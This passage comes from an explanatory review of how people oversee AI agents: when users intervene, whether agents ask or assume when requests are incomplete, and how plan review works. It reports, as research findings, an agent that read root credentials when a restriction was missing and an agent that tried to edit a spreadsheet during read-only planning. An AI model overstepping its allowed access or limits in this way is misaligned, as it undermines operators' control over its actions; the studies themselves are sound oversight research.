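| Style | How often they step in | When in the task | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom | Usually late | They tend to keep control and finish the task |
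| Hands-on | Often, with many steps | Fairly late | They alternate with the agent |
| Hands-off | Almost never | – | The agent does nearly everything |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | They make a short correction and hand back control |

The researchers set the number of groups at four, and 20 people are too few to establish that most users have one of these styles. The groups still show that when an agent behaves the same way, one user may correct it and another may do nothing.

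The takeover group appears to intervene later partly because the measure averages the positions of all the steps a person took, so the result doesn't show that this group's agents went wrong late. Suppose two people step in at step 5 of a ten-step task. One corrects a single click and hands back control, for an average position of 50%. The other carries out steps 5 to 10, for an average of 75%, and so appears to intervene later.

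People can also overlook a sign that is already on the screen. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 22 people supervised recorded runs of Operator, OpenAI's web agent, on sites with manipulative designs such as pre-ticked boxes. Participants typically stepped in at the first behaviour they didn't expect, such as when the agent skipped the terms and conditions. Otherwise they tended to accept its choices. One participant accepted the trash bags the agent had picked and only realised they might be too small when revisiting the site. Another said "I did not even see other ones" about the alternatives to the agent's choice.

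A person may also notice a wrong choice and wait to correct it, because changing it at the checkout is just as easy. So when a mismatch does cause an intervention, the sign of the mismatch had appeared by then, possibly much earlier.

### Predicting the next intervention

Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict, before each agent step, whether the user would intervene. Each model received the steps so far, a screenshot, a text outline of the page and the agent's proposed action. The researchers used 1,247 steps for training and 251 for testing, of which 37 were interventions. They left out the hands-off group because it had no interventions.

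The paper reports that training improved accuracy by 61.4–63.4 percentage points. The model Gemma 27B rose from 23.9% to 85.3%, and the smaller LLaVA 8B from 18.3% to 81.7%. However, users let the agent continue at 85.3% of the test steps, so a program that never predicted an intervention would match Gemma's score. Before training, Gemma scored so low because it predicted an intervention at nearly every step.

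Accuracy also ignores timing, so the researchers devised a score for each intervention that penalises false alarms before it:

timing score = σ(hit − 0.2 × sum of squared distances) ÷ σ(1)

Here "hit" is 1 if the model predicts an intervention at the right step and 0 otherwise. Each distance is measured from an earlier false alarm to that step, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the user steps in at step 6, a model that raises an alarm only there scores 1. With one extra alarm, the score drops to 0.94 if that alarm is at step 5 and to 0.14 if it is at step 2. A model that never raises an alarm would score 0.68 by the printed formula, but its score in the results is 0, so a miss evidently counts as 0.

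| Model | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts an intervention | 85.3% | 0% | 0% | – | 0 |
| Always predicts one | 14.7% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 22% | 17% | 1.3 | 0.147 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.1% | 32% | 26% | 1.3 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 43% | 28% | 1.6 | 0.262 |
| Gemma 27B before training | 23.9% | 92% | 88% | 1.05 | 0.187 |
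| Gemma 27B after training | 85.3% | 22% | 4% | 5.8 | 0.303 |

The trained Gemma caught 8 of the 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms, so half of its alarms were correct, compared with a base rate of about 15%. The likelihood ratio is a rough estimate because it rests on only eight hits. The three commercial models had no training on this data, and newer models have since replaced all three.

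Even with a perfect score, such a model would not be a mismatch detector. It would raise an alarm at a captcha, where the user and the agent agree about the task but the agent can't continue, and it would miss a wrong choice that the user overlooked. The timing score also penalizes early detection. If the agent ignores a price limit at step 2 and the user notices at step 6, an alarm at step 2 would be the most useful, but it counts as a false alarm, and the penalty is larger the earlier it comes before the user's reaction.

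A model of the user's reactions can still make an agent more pleasant to work with. Guo and colleagues built their trained models into a version of the agent called PlowPilot, which asked for help only when it predicted the user would intervene. Sixteen people tried it, four of them from the original group. Their ratings, averaged over six questions, were 36.8% higher than those the original 20 participants gave CowPilot. The average rating for saving time, for example, rose from 4.05 to 5.25 out of 7.

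However, the researchers did not assign people at random to the two versions, and the twelve newcomers had never used the old one. The ratings measure only satisfaction, so an agent that interrupts less could earn better ratings while missing more mismatches.

### Interruptions in everyday use

AI companies can observe far more people, though their published figures are mostly about coding. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let it run without approving each action, so they may have been interrupting it when needed instead of checking every action beforehand. A low interruption rate can therefore mean that people are catching mistakes when they approve actions.

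Anthropic had a language model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. In only 5% did the user change the requirements. Most mismatches would fall in the first group, but so would interruptions where the user added technical facts they had not yet mentioned and that had nothing to do with the goal.

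The analysis doesn't show how early in a turn people interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which roughly limits how late a typical interruption could come. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each user message set off about ten agent actions on average. A user who checks only when the agent stops may therefore discover a wrong first action after about nine more.

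### Requests that change midway

In these records of real use, nobody knows exactly when a mismatch began. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the mismatch into the task. They took 165 web tasks with known answers, had a language model introduce a flaw into each request, and corrected the flaw in a later message. To time the correction, they usually counted the steps the agent took when given only the flawed request, and sent the message after 60% of that number.

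The results for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six models they tested, show how much depended on that message.

| What the message did | Success without the message | Success with the message |
|---|---|---|
| Added a missing requirement | 13% | 55% |
| Corrected a mistake | 2% | 54% |
| Withdrew an extra detail | 30% | 52% |

An agent given a wrong detail almost never reached the right result by itself. An unnecessary detail did less harm, since the agent sometimes found the right answer anyway. But even with the message, the agent failed on nearly half the tasks. The experiment doesn't show how many of those failures the interruption caused, because it had no runs that began with the correct request.

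Zou and colleagues also varied when the message arrived. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 47% of tasks when it came a fifth of the way through and on 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 47% to 42%. They conclude that weaker models handle late messages less well, but their table gives identical results for two of them at three of the four positions, which suggests a copying error.

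Opus's results do not show that a late correction is harmless, because the researchers designed the messages not to invalidate work already done. When an operator explains after the deletion that she only wanted a list of duplicates, her correction does invalidate that work. The messages also arrived on schedule, whatever the agent was doing, so the experiment did not measure how soon a person would have noticed the problem.

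It does show what to watch for after a correction. In one task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. It had already entered a starting point when the user added that the trip should begin at Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In a failed run, the agent could acknowledge the message but leave the old starting point in the form, and so answer for the wrong route. In a successful run, it changed the form and recalculated before answering. An operator who checks the "From" box can tell the runs apart before the agent answers.

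## Agents that must ask or assume when instructions are incomplete

Zou and colleagues sent their corrections on a schedule, but an agent can also ask for a correction. When a request fits several tasks, the agent must first choose between asking the operator which one she means and picking one to start. This choice comes early and is often the first of the agent's actions that she can see.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, sorts their responses to vague requests into three classes: asking a question, stating an assumption and carrying on, and showing no sign of having noticed a gap. An operator can learn as much from a stated assumption as from a question, but only by reading it before the work is done. She et al. count acting on one of several possible interpretations without asking as a misalignment in itself. However, if the agent guesses right, its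 understanding of the task matches the human's.

In experiments on whether agents ask or assume, as in Zou and colleagues' work, researchers know what the operator meant because they start with clear requests and remove details. They can also count the questions an agent asks when nothing is missing, which gives a false-alarm rate that records of pushback don't provide.

### A hidden task and a vague first message

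Dai and colleagues model the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). After each action in a POMDP, the agent gets a clue about a state it can't see and updates its beliefs before choosing its next action. In this case, the hidden state includes the task the user has in mind, and the clues are the user's messages. At each turn, the agent either continues the conversation or commits to a task.

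The researchers began with fully specified shopping, professional and programming tasks, and made each one vague in four steps.

1. A language model writes an opening message at one of three levels of vagueness. For a toy excavator, the vaguest is the "keep him busy" request, and the most concrete describes a small child who loves construction vehicles.
2. The true task joins 14 similar ones on a list of candidates. For products, these come from a real search. For the other tasks, a language model changes details such as the size of a deposit.
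3. Another language model plays the user. It answers only what the agent asks, in a sentence or two, and may have no preference yet. After each exchange, its idea of what it wants moves towards the true task, but only as far as the conversation justifies.
4. After each turn the agent ranks the candidates in a separate conversation, so the list can't give anything away. It succeeds if the true task is first when it commits.

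| Opening message | Shopping | Professional work | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguest | 22% | 28% | 32% |
| Middle | 24% | 39% | 42% |
| Most concrete | 28% | 88% | 78% |

These are averages over 14 models. The low rates of 22–32% apply to the vaguest requests. A more concrete first message removed most of the problem except in shopping, which stayed hard, probably because the candidates were so alike.

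With the vaguest requests, the GPT-5.4 models committed to an answer after one to three turns on average, Claude and Gemini after about four to six, and the Qwen3.5 models after six to nine. All of them had instructions to ask rather than assume, but they ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Taking more turns didn't guarantee success, since the smallest Qwen3.5 model still identified only 16% of the products. GPT-5.4 didn't always commit early, and took about 12 turns when real people described something they had already bought.

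Dai and colleagues also had 50 people take the agent's place, each talking to the simulated user about one of five products. These people identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model. When the models ranked the candidates using the people's conversations instead of their own, their median success rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models could evidently use good answers but had not asked the questions needed to get them.

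### Software tasks with details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten 500 reports of software problems, removing details such as error messages. A simulated user kept the full report and could answer the agent's questions from it. When the instructions required agents to ask, every model solved more problems than it did with the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full reports.

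Without instructions encouraging questions, the models almost never asked any. The researchers therefore varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions, and gave each agent either a short or a full report. The likelihood ratios in the table compare short reports with full ones.

| Model and instruction | Asked about short reports | Asked about full reports | Likelihood ratio of a question | Likelihood ratio of silence |
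|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, may ask if anything is unclear | 56% | 8% | 7 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told that asking is critical | 82% | 3% | 27 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, told to check that all is clear | 91% | 24% | 3.8 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told to check that all is clear | 91% | 95% | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any of the instructions | 0% | 0% | – | 1 |

A question from Sonnet 4 was good evidence that something was missing from the instructions, but a question from Llama was useless as evidence because Llama asked about nearly everything. Qwen's silence was equally uninformative. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the differences show that an operator needs to know an agent's habits to interpret its questions or its silence.

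The experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, because models that didn't ask early rarely did so later. The shortened reports also contained fewer concrete details, such as code and error messages, than most real incomplete reports, so gaps in real reports may be harder to notice.

Other benchmarks remove information in similar ways. *ClarEval* (2026) edits programming exercises by leaving out details, deleting constraints or making the wording vague. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) strips words such as "black" and "leather" from shopping requests and tests whether agents ask for clarification of the edited requests but not the originals.

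### Which gaps agents ask about

More recent models still seldom ask, and they ask least about constraints. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports 20,160 runs on 48 tasks, each with one complete version and six incomplete ones. The runs used five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees).

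| What the request lacked | Agent asked | Agent finished the work | Agent kept to the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 77% | 99% |
| A clear goal | 13% | 26% | 94% |
| Any stated goal | 32% | 14% | 93% |
| Clear context, such as which file to use | 12% | 30% | 92% |
| Key parts of the context | 16% | 21% | 92% |
| Clear constraints | 6% | 72% | 47% |
| Relevant constraints | 5% | 78% | 5% |

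An agent without a goal often can't tell what to produce, while an agent missing a constraint finishes as often as usual. But no run with missing constraints both finished the work and kept to the rules. In one group of runs, an agent setting up a storage bucket read a file of root credentials every time the restriction was missing, and never when it was present. The operator at the mail-order firm who forgets to say that customers must keep their order history should therefore not count on the agent to ask about it.

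Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that system's average result on the complete request. Success with a missing goal rose from 12.5% to 36.6%, but success with missing constraints rose only from 0% to 3.2%, because agents asked questions in so few of those runs.

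How often agents asked also depended on the harness. They asked in 27% of incomplete tasks in a harness called NullClaw, and in 9–11% in the other three. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of incomplete tasks in NullClaw and in 3% in another harness, OpenClaw. Knowing an agent's model is therefore not enough to judge what it means when the agent doesn't ask.

### Asking where the readings diverge

An agent can find useful questions by trying several readings of a request and checking whether they lead to different results. ClarifyGPT samples several programs from the same request, runs them on the same inputs and asks a question if their outputs differ. But outputs can also differ because one program has a bug, so ClarifyGPT asks many needless questions.

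*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by testing one possible question at a time. Its method is for writing programs, but it could also work for the customer records.

1. The model lists possible questions, such as "Should I delete the duplicates or list them?" and "Should I sort the table before comparing records?", with two plausible answers to each.
2. It drops questions that don't concern the required behaviour or that the request already answers.
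3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second.
4. It runs all six on at least seven shared inputs, here small copies of the customer table. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for an answer agree on it, which guards against a single bug.
5. It keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input. Deleting leaves fewer rows than listing, so the first question stays. Sorting first makes no difference to the result, so the second goes.
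6. It asks the most useful remaining question, then checks whether the answer has settled any of the others.

Fang and colleagues tested this on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, with at most five questions per task. The figures are averages over four models.

| Method | Questions that were needed | Needed questions that it asked |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides for itself | 42% | 19% |
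| A second agent reviews the decision (Ask-or-Assume) | 33% | 24% |
| Compare sampled programs (ClarifyGPT) | 17% | 28% |
| Compare programs for each answer (CONTRA) | 45% | 38% |

The benchmark has a fixed list of needed questions, so a sensible question that isn't on it counts as unnecessary. But the best method also missed most of the questions on the list. Comparing programs can also discard a needed question. For example, if no copy of the customer table contains an archived customer, a program that includes archived customers in the clean-up will give the same output as one that leaves them out. With GPT-5-mini, leaving out the comparison lowered the share of asked questions that were needed from 36% to 28%, but raised the share of needed questions that were asked from 35% to 39%.

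### When a question is worth its cost

A difference between readings may be too small to justify interrupting someone. The agent can weigh the two with a rule much like the one Seo and colleagues' coach used:

ask if expected loss without asking − expected loss after the answer > cost of the question

Suppose the agent considers two readings of the clean-up request and measures losses in minutes of the operator's time. If it deletes the records when she wanted a list, restoring them takes 200 minutes. If it makes a list when she wanted the records deleted, she loses 5 minutes telling it to go ahead. A question takes 2 minutes of her time and establishes which reading she meant, so the expected loss after her answer is zero.

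| Agent's probability that she wants a list | Expected loss from deleting | Expected loss from listing | Best choice without asking | Loss a question avoids | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 1 | List | 1 | No |
| 30% | 60 | 3.5 | List | 3.5 | Yes |
| 2% | 4 | 4.9 | Delete | 4 | Yes |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | Delete | 0 | No |

In the second row, the agent thinks she probably wants the records deleted, but if it doesn't ask, its best choice is still to make a list, because making one by mistake wastes little time. The question therefore saves 3.5 minutes, not 60. If she could answer only half of such questions, each would save 1.75 minutes on average and would no longer be worth asking.

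Dai and colleagues' scoring also penalizes each turn. An agent's score is 1.5 times the position of the true task, on a scale from 0 for last to 1 for first, minus 0.02 for each turn. Moving the true task up one place among the 15 adds about 0.107, which offsets the penalty for just over five turns. Under this scoring, committing early is seldom worthwhile if another question would help at all, though a busy operator might want a larger penalty for each turn.

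### What a question reveals

A question can expose a mismatch before anyone answers it. If the agent asks "Should I keep the oldest or the newest record in each group?", it evidently assumes that the others will be deleted. The operator wanted a list, so she learns from the question that the agent is planning a different task. Suppose an agent that plans to delete records would ask this 30% of the time, and one that plans to list them would ask it 1% of the time, perhaps to decide which record to show first. The question then has a likelihood ratio of 30 in favor of deletion, more than twice that of the drafted delete command, and it may come earlier.

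An open question from an agent reveals less about how it understands the task. One agent in Huang and colleagues' experiment had to set up access to a shared folder without knowing the goal. It inspected the folder's policy and then wrote, "Please specify the desired permission configuration and required final action." This shows that the agent noticed that information was missing, but not what it would have done without an answer.

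The operator may answer the more revealing question without thinking about why the agent asked it. If she replies "the newest", the agent may take her reply as permission to delete the rest. Stating the assumption before the question, as in a good readback, would reduce this risk. Tests with simulated users don't measure how often people would miss the assumption, because simulated users read every message and answer what the agent asks.

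### Why silence is weak evidence

In the last row of the table of losses, the agent assigns zero probability to the operator wanting a list, so it gains nothing by asking. If she does want a list, the agent follows the rule correctly and still deletes the records without asking. Comparing sampled readings fails in the same way if every sample assumes deletion. To the operator, an agent that sees only one reading looks the same as an agent that has understood her.

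By a rough estimate from Huang and colleagues' results, an agent's silence is only weak evidence that a request is complete. Suppose that 20% of requests lack a constraint that matters, and that agents never ask needless questions. Because agents stay silent 95% of the time when such a constraint is missing, silence lowers the probability of a missing constraint only from 20% to about 19%. If 20% of requests instead lacked a goal, which agents ask about more often, silence would lower the probability of a missing goal from 20% to about 15%.

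Dai and colleagues measured how certain some of the models were when they committed to a choice, using the probabilities each gave to the 15 candidates. They counted a model as confident if its uncertainty was below that of the median run. On the vaguest professional and programming tasks, GPT-5.4-mini was both confident and wrong in about 48% of runs. Reinforcement learning on shopping conversations cut the smallest Qwen3.5 model's share of confident errors from 53% to 19%, mostly by making it less certain of its wrong choices, as its share of correct choices rose only from 15% to 24%.

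An agent can also notice a gap in its instructions and still not ask about it. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes agents that turn an engineer's written brief into settings for a design calculation and label each assumption they make. When the researchers let the agent ask questions only about those assumptions, it did not ask about them, so the operator would have learned more from reading the labels than from waiting for a question.

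### The cost of too many questions

Telling an agent to ask whenever it likes can lead to needless questions. When the same agents could ask without restriction, the main model corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions that the briefs already answered. Restricting questions to items the model had assumed eliminated those 45 but lost three correct results. The paper suggests requiring the agent to settle every assumption that would change the design, but does not test this.

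Needless questions take time and may teach operators to answer without reading, much as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands more often after many prompts. They can also make the work worse. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies the questions coding agents ask before they start, found that extra questions brought in irrelevant or unusable information that cancelled out any benefit.

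An agent can avoid some questions by looking for the answers first. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per problem and Qwen 3 Coder about six, yet they obtained similar amounts of information. Sonnet explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Deepseek-v2 asked immediately, often about technical details that the user didn't know. For the customer records, reading the table first is harmless and could make the question more precise. The agent's question therefore doesn't have to be its first action, but it should come before the first step that is hard to undo.

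### Reviewing open choices before acting on a plan

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, propose a check between reading a plan and acting on it, which they added to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. After the agent reads a plan it intends to carry out, the software prompts it to check whether the plan settles what to optimise, how to judge the result, what the agent may change and when the result is acceptable. If an important choice is still open, the agent must ask about it before doing any work that depends on it. Some coding agents also ask questions in a plan mode, where the operator reviews the whole plan, but with this check she sees only the open choices.

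In one case, the agent had to choose the best setting for a program that sorts items into two groups. The plan mentioned both accuracy, the share of all items sorted correctly, and recall, the share of the sought-after items that the program finds. It didn't say which mattered more. One setting had 70% accuracy and 100% recall, and the other had 80% accuracy and 33% recall. Without the check, the agent chose the more accurate setting and explained its assumption only in its final message. With the check, it asked first, and the user chose accuracy.

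The first agent had therefore guessed correctly. The check let the user make the decision, but in this case there was no mismatch to prevent. Sun and colleagues ran the task only once with the check and once without, so the comparison can't show how often the check would change the result.

The researchers did measure false alarms in a related test, in which three models looked for important choices left open by a program's written requirements. With the researchers' method of organising the evidence, the models caught 76–84% of 50 such cases and wrongly flagged 16–22% of 50 others. The models were judging finished code, which may be easier or harder than judging a plan. If the same rates applied to plans, and one plan in five left an important choice open, about half of the agent's questions would be unnecessary.

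## Three experiments on reviewing a plan before execution

Unlike Sun and colleagues' check, a plan mode also lets the operator object to choices the agent made without realizing there was anything to ask about. Whether this helps depends on what the plan says, how closely the operator reads it and whether the agent follows it.

### How a plan mode works

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have plan modes, and Microsoft has added one to its agent in Excel. The details vary, but they usually follow this sequence.

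1. The operator turns on plan mode and describes the task. The agent can now read things but not change them. For the customer records, it could open the table and count the shared email addresses.
2. The agent asks about anything that seems unclear.
3. It writes a plan, usually a list of steps.
4. The operator approves the plan, edits it or asks for changes. If she asks for changes, the agent writes a new version.
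5. After she approves, the agent can make changes again and carries out the plan.

Everything before the fifth step is an early action, because there is nothing yet to undo.

An instruction to the agent is not enough to enforce the read-only rule. In their Excel prototype, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, 2026) first gave one agent the instructions for both planning and execution, and it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while it was still planning. They then gave the planning to a separate agent that had no editing tools.

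Two research systems keep the operator involved after the work begins. Magentic-UI, a web agent, lets her change the plan beforehand, approve or reject critical actions, and take over if the agent gets stuck. Cocoa lets her assign some steps to herself and others to the agent, look at intermediate results, and revise the plan as they go. This suits an operator who doesn't know what she wants until she sees a first result.

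### Flawed plans that looked fine

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell a good plan from a flawed one. In the experiment, 248 people carried out six everyday tasks with an assistant, in a simulation where no real money moved. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now a very old model. About half the participants could edit the assistant's plan, and the rest had to accept it. Independently of that, about half could correct each action as the assistant carried out the plan.

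For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant it covered the whole task with all the necessary details. A participant's trust was calibrated if they trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower. A group's score is the share of its members whose trust was calibrated. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the four groups.

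| Task | Flaw in the assistant's plan | Calibrated trust | Quality if nobody could edit it | Quality if people could edit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Both trades are in one step | 0.11–0.27 | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Pay a credit card bill | No step finds the full card number | 0.11–0.21 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Book a TV repair | The last step matches none of the assistant's tools | 0.03–0.10 | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 |
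| Set alarms | None | 0.80–0.97 | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Book flights | None | 0.82–0.90 | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 |
| Plan a trip | None | 0.75–0.85 | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 |

The high scores on the good plans do not show that people recognised them as good. Someone who trusted all six of the assistant's plans would be right about three and score 0.50 overall, and the four groups averaged 0.50 or 0.51. In the two groups that could not edit, people distrusted flawed and good plans equally often, 12.7% of the time, so their distrust was little or no evidence that a plan was flawed (a likelihood ratio of about 1). The flawed plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, which should, if anything, have made participants more careful.

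Editing did more harm than good. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their edits improved the currency plan, and the assistant then completed both trades in 10–13% of runs, up from 0%. But the edits made all three good plans worse on average. In the alarm task, correct results fell from 89–95% of runs to 75–82%. One participant found planning hard and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

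These flaws, though, were planning errors and hardly differences of interpretation. The currency plan listed both trades, so the assistant had evidently understood that the user wanted two. But its software turned each main step into a single action and dropped the second trade. To notice this, a participant had to remember a formatting rule from the tutorial. An operator who wants a list of duplicates and reads "delete the older records" can notice the problem just by knowing what she wants. People may be much better at noticing that kind of problem, but this experiment can't show whether they are.

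The scores also measure agreement with the researchers' ratings, and a plan's rating didn't always predict the result. According to the results table, the assistant paid the credit card bill correctly in 78% of fully automatic runs, although the paper's appendix describes the step missing from that plan as fatal. It planned the trip correctly in only 6% of such runs, even though the trip plan had the top rating. The plan included a step to choose an itinerary, but the assistant often chose one that didn't match the request, which nobody could have foreseen from the plan. When people could correct each action, the success rate for the trip rose to 22–23%.

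### Questions before the plan

Kumar and colleagues studied what people ask for and when they think of it. They had 24 regular spreadsheet users each do one task with the planning prototype and a similar task with an agent that started work at once. Some built a household budget and a personal schedule from scratch. Others chose a holiday and a film from large tables of data. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers traced each new requirement to what prompted it.

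| What prompted the requirement | With planning | Without planning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the agent did | 46% | 64% |
| A question from the agent | 37% | 1% |
| Seeing the plan | 7% | – |
| Seeing changes to the spreadsheet | 10% | 35% |

Participants stated about as many new requirements with planning (6.5) as without it (6.4), so planning mainly led them to state requirements earlier. Most of this effect came from the agent's questions, and participants answered 88 of the 99 it asked. The plan itself prompted few requirements, but it might have prompted more without the questions, which came first and had probably already drawn out many of the same requirements.

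Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan they saw. Two edited its text directly, although 14 praised the option. Many first plans may have been right because they followed a round of questions. The record doesn't show how many of the 14 participants who made no changes checked their plans closely.

The finished spreadsheets were nearly the same with or without planning. Without it, people got what they wanted by looking at the agent's work and asking for changes, and they finished slightly sooner, in 8.8 minutes on average compared with 10.4. An unwanted chart is easy to delete, so catching it early helped little. Early detection would matter more for the operator who lost customer records, because that mistake is harder to undo.

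The tasks also had no right answer. If someone adds an income source to her budget after being asked about income sources, the agent may have been about to leave out something she already wanted, or the question may have given her the idea. We can't tell which from the count of requirements, as with the web users who discovered their preferences when they saw the agent's first choice.

### Approving without reading

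For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review plans at work. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or going straight past them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One would read at most a page before accepting, and later found that reading a section they had skipped would have saved half an hour. Another said they had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" because an agent repeatedly asked for confirmation. Felder and colleagues call this rubber-stamping, and Anthropic's testers seem to have developed the same habit.

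Skimming a plan is reasonable when a later check will catch the problem. One developer spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line, and others accepted plans because they could reverse the changes later. But another developer barely reviewed finished code, having already seen the main ideas in the plan. Someone with both habits would review neither carefully, skimming the plan because the code review was still to come and the code because they had already approved the plan.

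Felder and colleagues cite a trial of HULA, a system in which engineers must approve a plan before the agent writes code. The engineers approved 82% of the plans. An approval rate alone can't show whether most plans were good or the engineers seldom examined them closely. That would require a separate assessment of the plans.

### Plans with marked assumptions

Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, an extension for a code editor that makes the important parts of a plan easier to find. The agent has to set out several things separately:

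- what it assumes, and whether the evidence is in the code, comes from elsewhere or doesn't exist yet
- which important decisions it has made, and what it rejected
- what it will leave out, and which sources it could not inspect
- how to check that each phase is complete.

After writing a draft, the agent rereads it for unstated assumptions. The detailed instructions stay hidden until the developer opens them. She can comment on any passage, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a test. An assumption stands unless she rejects it, because Felder and colleagues feared that asking her to confirm each one would lead to more rubber-stamping. The drawback is that an assumption she accepted looks the same as one she never read.

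Sixteen developers planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Both features were for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of the developers knew. One feature let users recover deleted bookmarks, and the other let them put a list in their own order. The developers stopped when they were satisfied with a plan. The researchers split everything the developers had asked for or commented on into single requests.

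| What the developer's request concerned | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or other evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Required behaviour of the software | 15 | 7 |
| How to build it | 6 | 7 |
| An explanation | 17 | 11 |
| More detail | 8 | 3 |
| The plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| Steering the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| Approval of a particular part | 8 | 0 |

The second row comes closest to counting mismatches, but it includes additions as well as corrections. For example, one developer asked for deleted bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days, with a display of the days remaining. The original request had made automatic deletion optional, so the agent hadn't misread anything.

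Reviewing and revising a plan took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 without, including the time the agent spent on revisions. Developers averaged one request about required behaviour every 19 minutes in both conditions. Waypoint may therefore have led developers to correct more behaviour mainly by getting them to spend longer on the plan. That would still be useful, but an operator in a hurry could not expect the same benefit.

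The extra time did not measurably improve understanding either. After each session, the developers answered three questions from memory about the code and the plan, and their scores did not differ significantly. The test was coarse, and the developers were new to the code. But they were more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan without further changes (3.88 against 3.38 on a five-point scale), and they felt better able to judge its assumptions. If their understanding was no better, the clearer layout had made them more confident without giving them better grounds for it.

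The requests in this experiment also appear to have been clear enough that plan review had few serious mismatches to prevent. Felder and colleagues had agents build all 32 approved plans, and every result passed the tests of what the original request required. So did all 16 results that agents built without a plan. The tests covered the database and the server but not what users see on screen.

### What a plan reveals and what it hides

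Suppose one agent takes the clean-up request to mean listing the duplicates and another takes it to mean deleting them. Their plans could look like this.

| Part of the plan | Agent that will list them | Agent that will delete them |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Read the table, identify duplicates, process them, check the result | The same |
| Assumption | A shared email address suggests the same customer | The newest record in each group is the one to keep |
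| Exclusion | The customer table will not change | The orders table will not change |
| Test of completion | Every group of duplicates is in the file | A search for duplicates finds none |

The steps have a likelihood ratio of 1, so reading them more carefully doesn't help the operator detect a misunderstanding. They are also the most reassuring part of the plan, because they are orderly and she agrees with every one. The other three rows differ in ways she can recognise without knowing anything about databases.

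Of these, the test of completion may be the most dependable. An agent states an assumption only if it realises it is making one, and an agent that has never considered listing the duplicates may not think to mention that it will delete records. An agent asked for a test has to describe the finished work, so the misunderstanding can show even if the agent has no doubts. The test must be specific, though, because "The duplicates have been handled" could mean that they were listed or deleted.

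Real plans are often as generic as those steps. *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) prints a plan from Magentic-UI whose steps include going to the website the user named and searching for content. It also shows a web agent choosing a round trip from a menu when the user had asked for a one-way flight. A step such as "enter the flight details" would look the same whether the agent was going to choose a one-way flight or a round trip. The agent may well have understood the request and clicked on the wrong item, in which case even a detailed plan would have looked right.

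Adding detail gives people more to read. Kumar and colleagues limited their plans to seven steps of one sentence each, with no technical details. A short plan can still be specific where it matters. In their illustration, a user reviewing a household budget sees that the expenses include debt payments, which she doesn't have, and removes them. One of He and colleagues' participants complained that the plans were "far, far too detailed", but those details did not help people find the flaws. Waypoint tries to solve this by showing the consequential choices and collapsing the rest, but the experiment changed the whole workflow at once, so we can't tell how much the marked assumptions, the exclusions or the tests each contributed.

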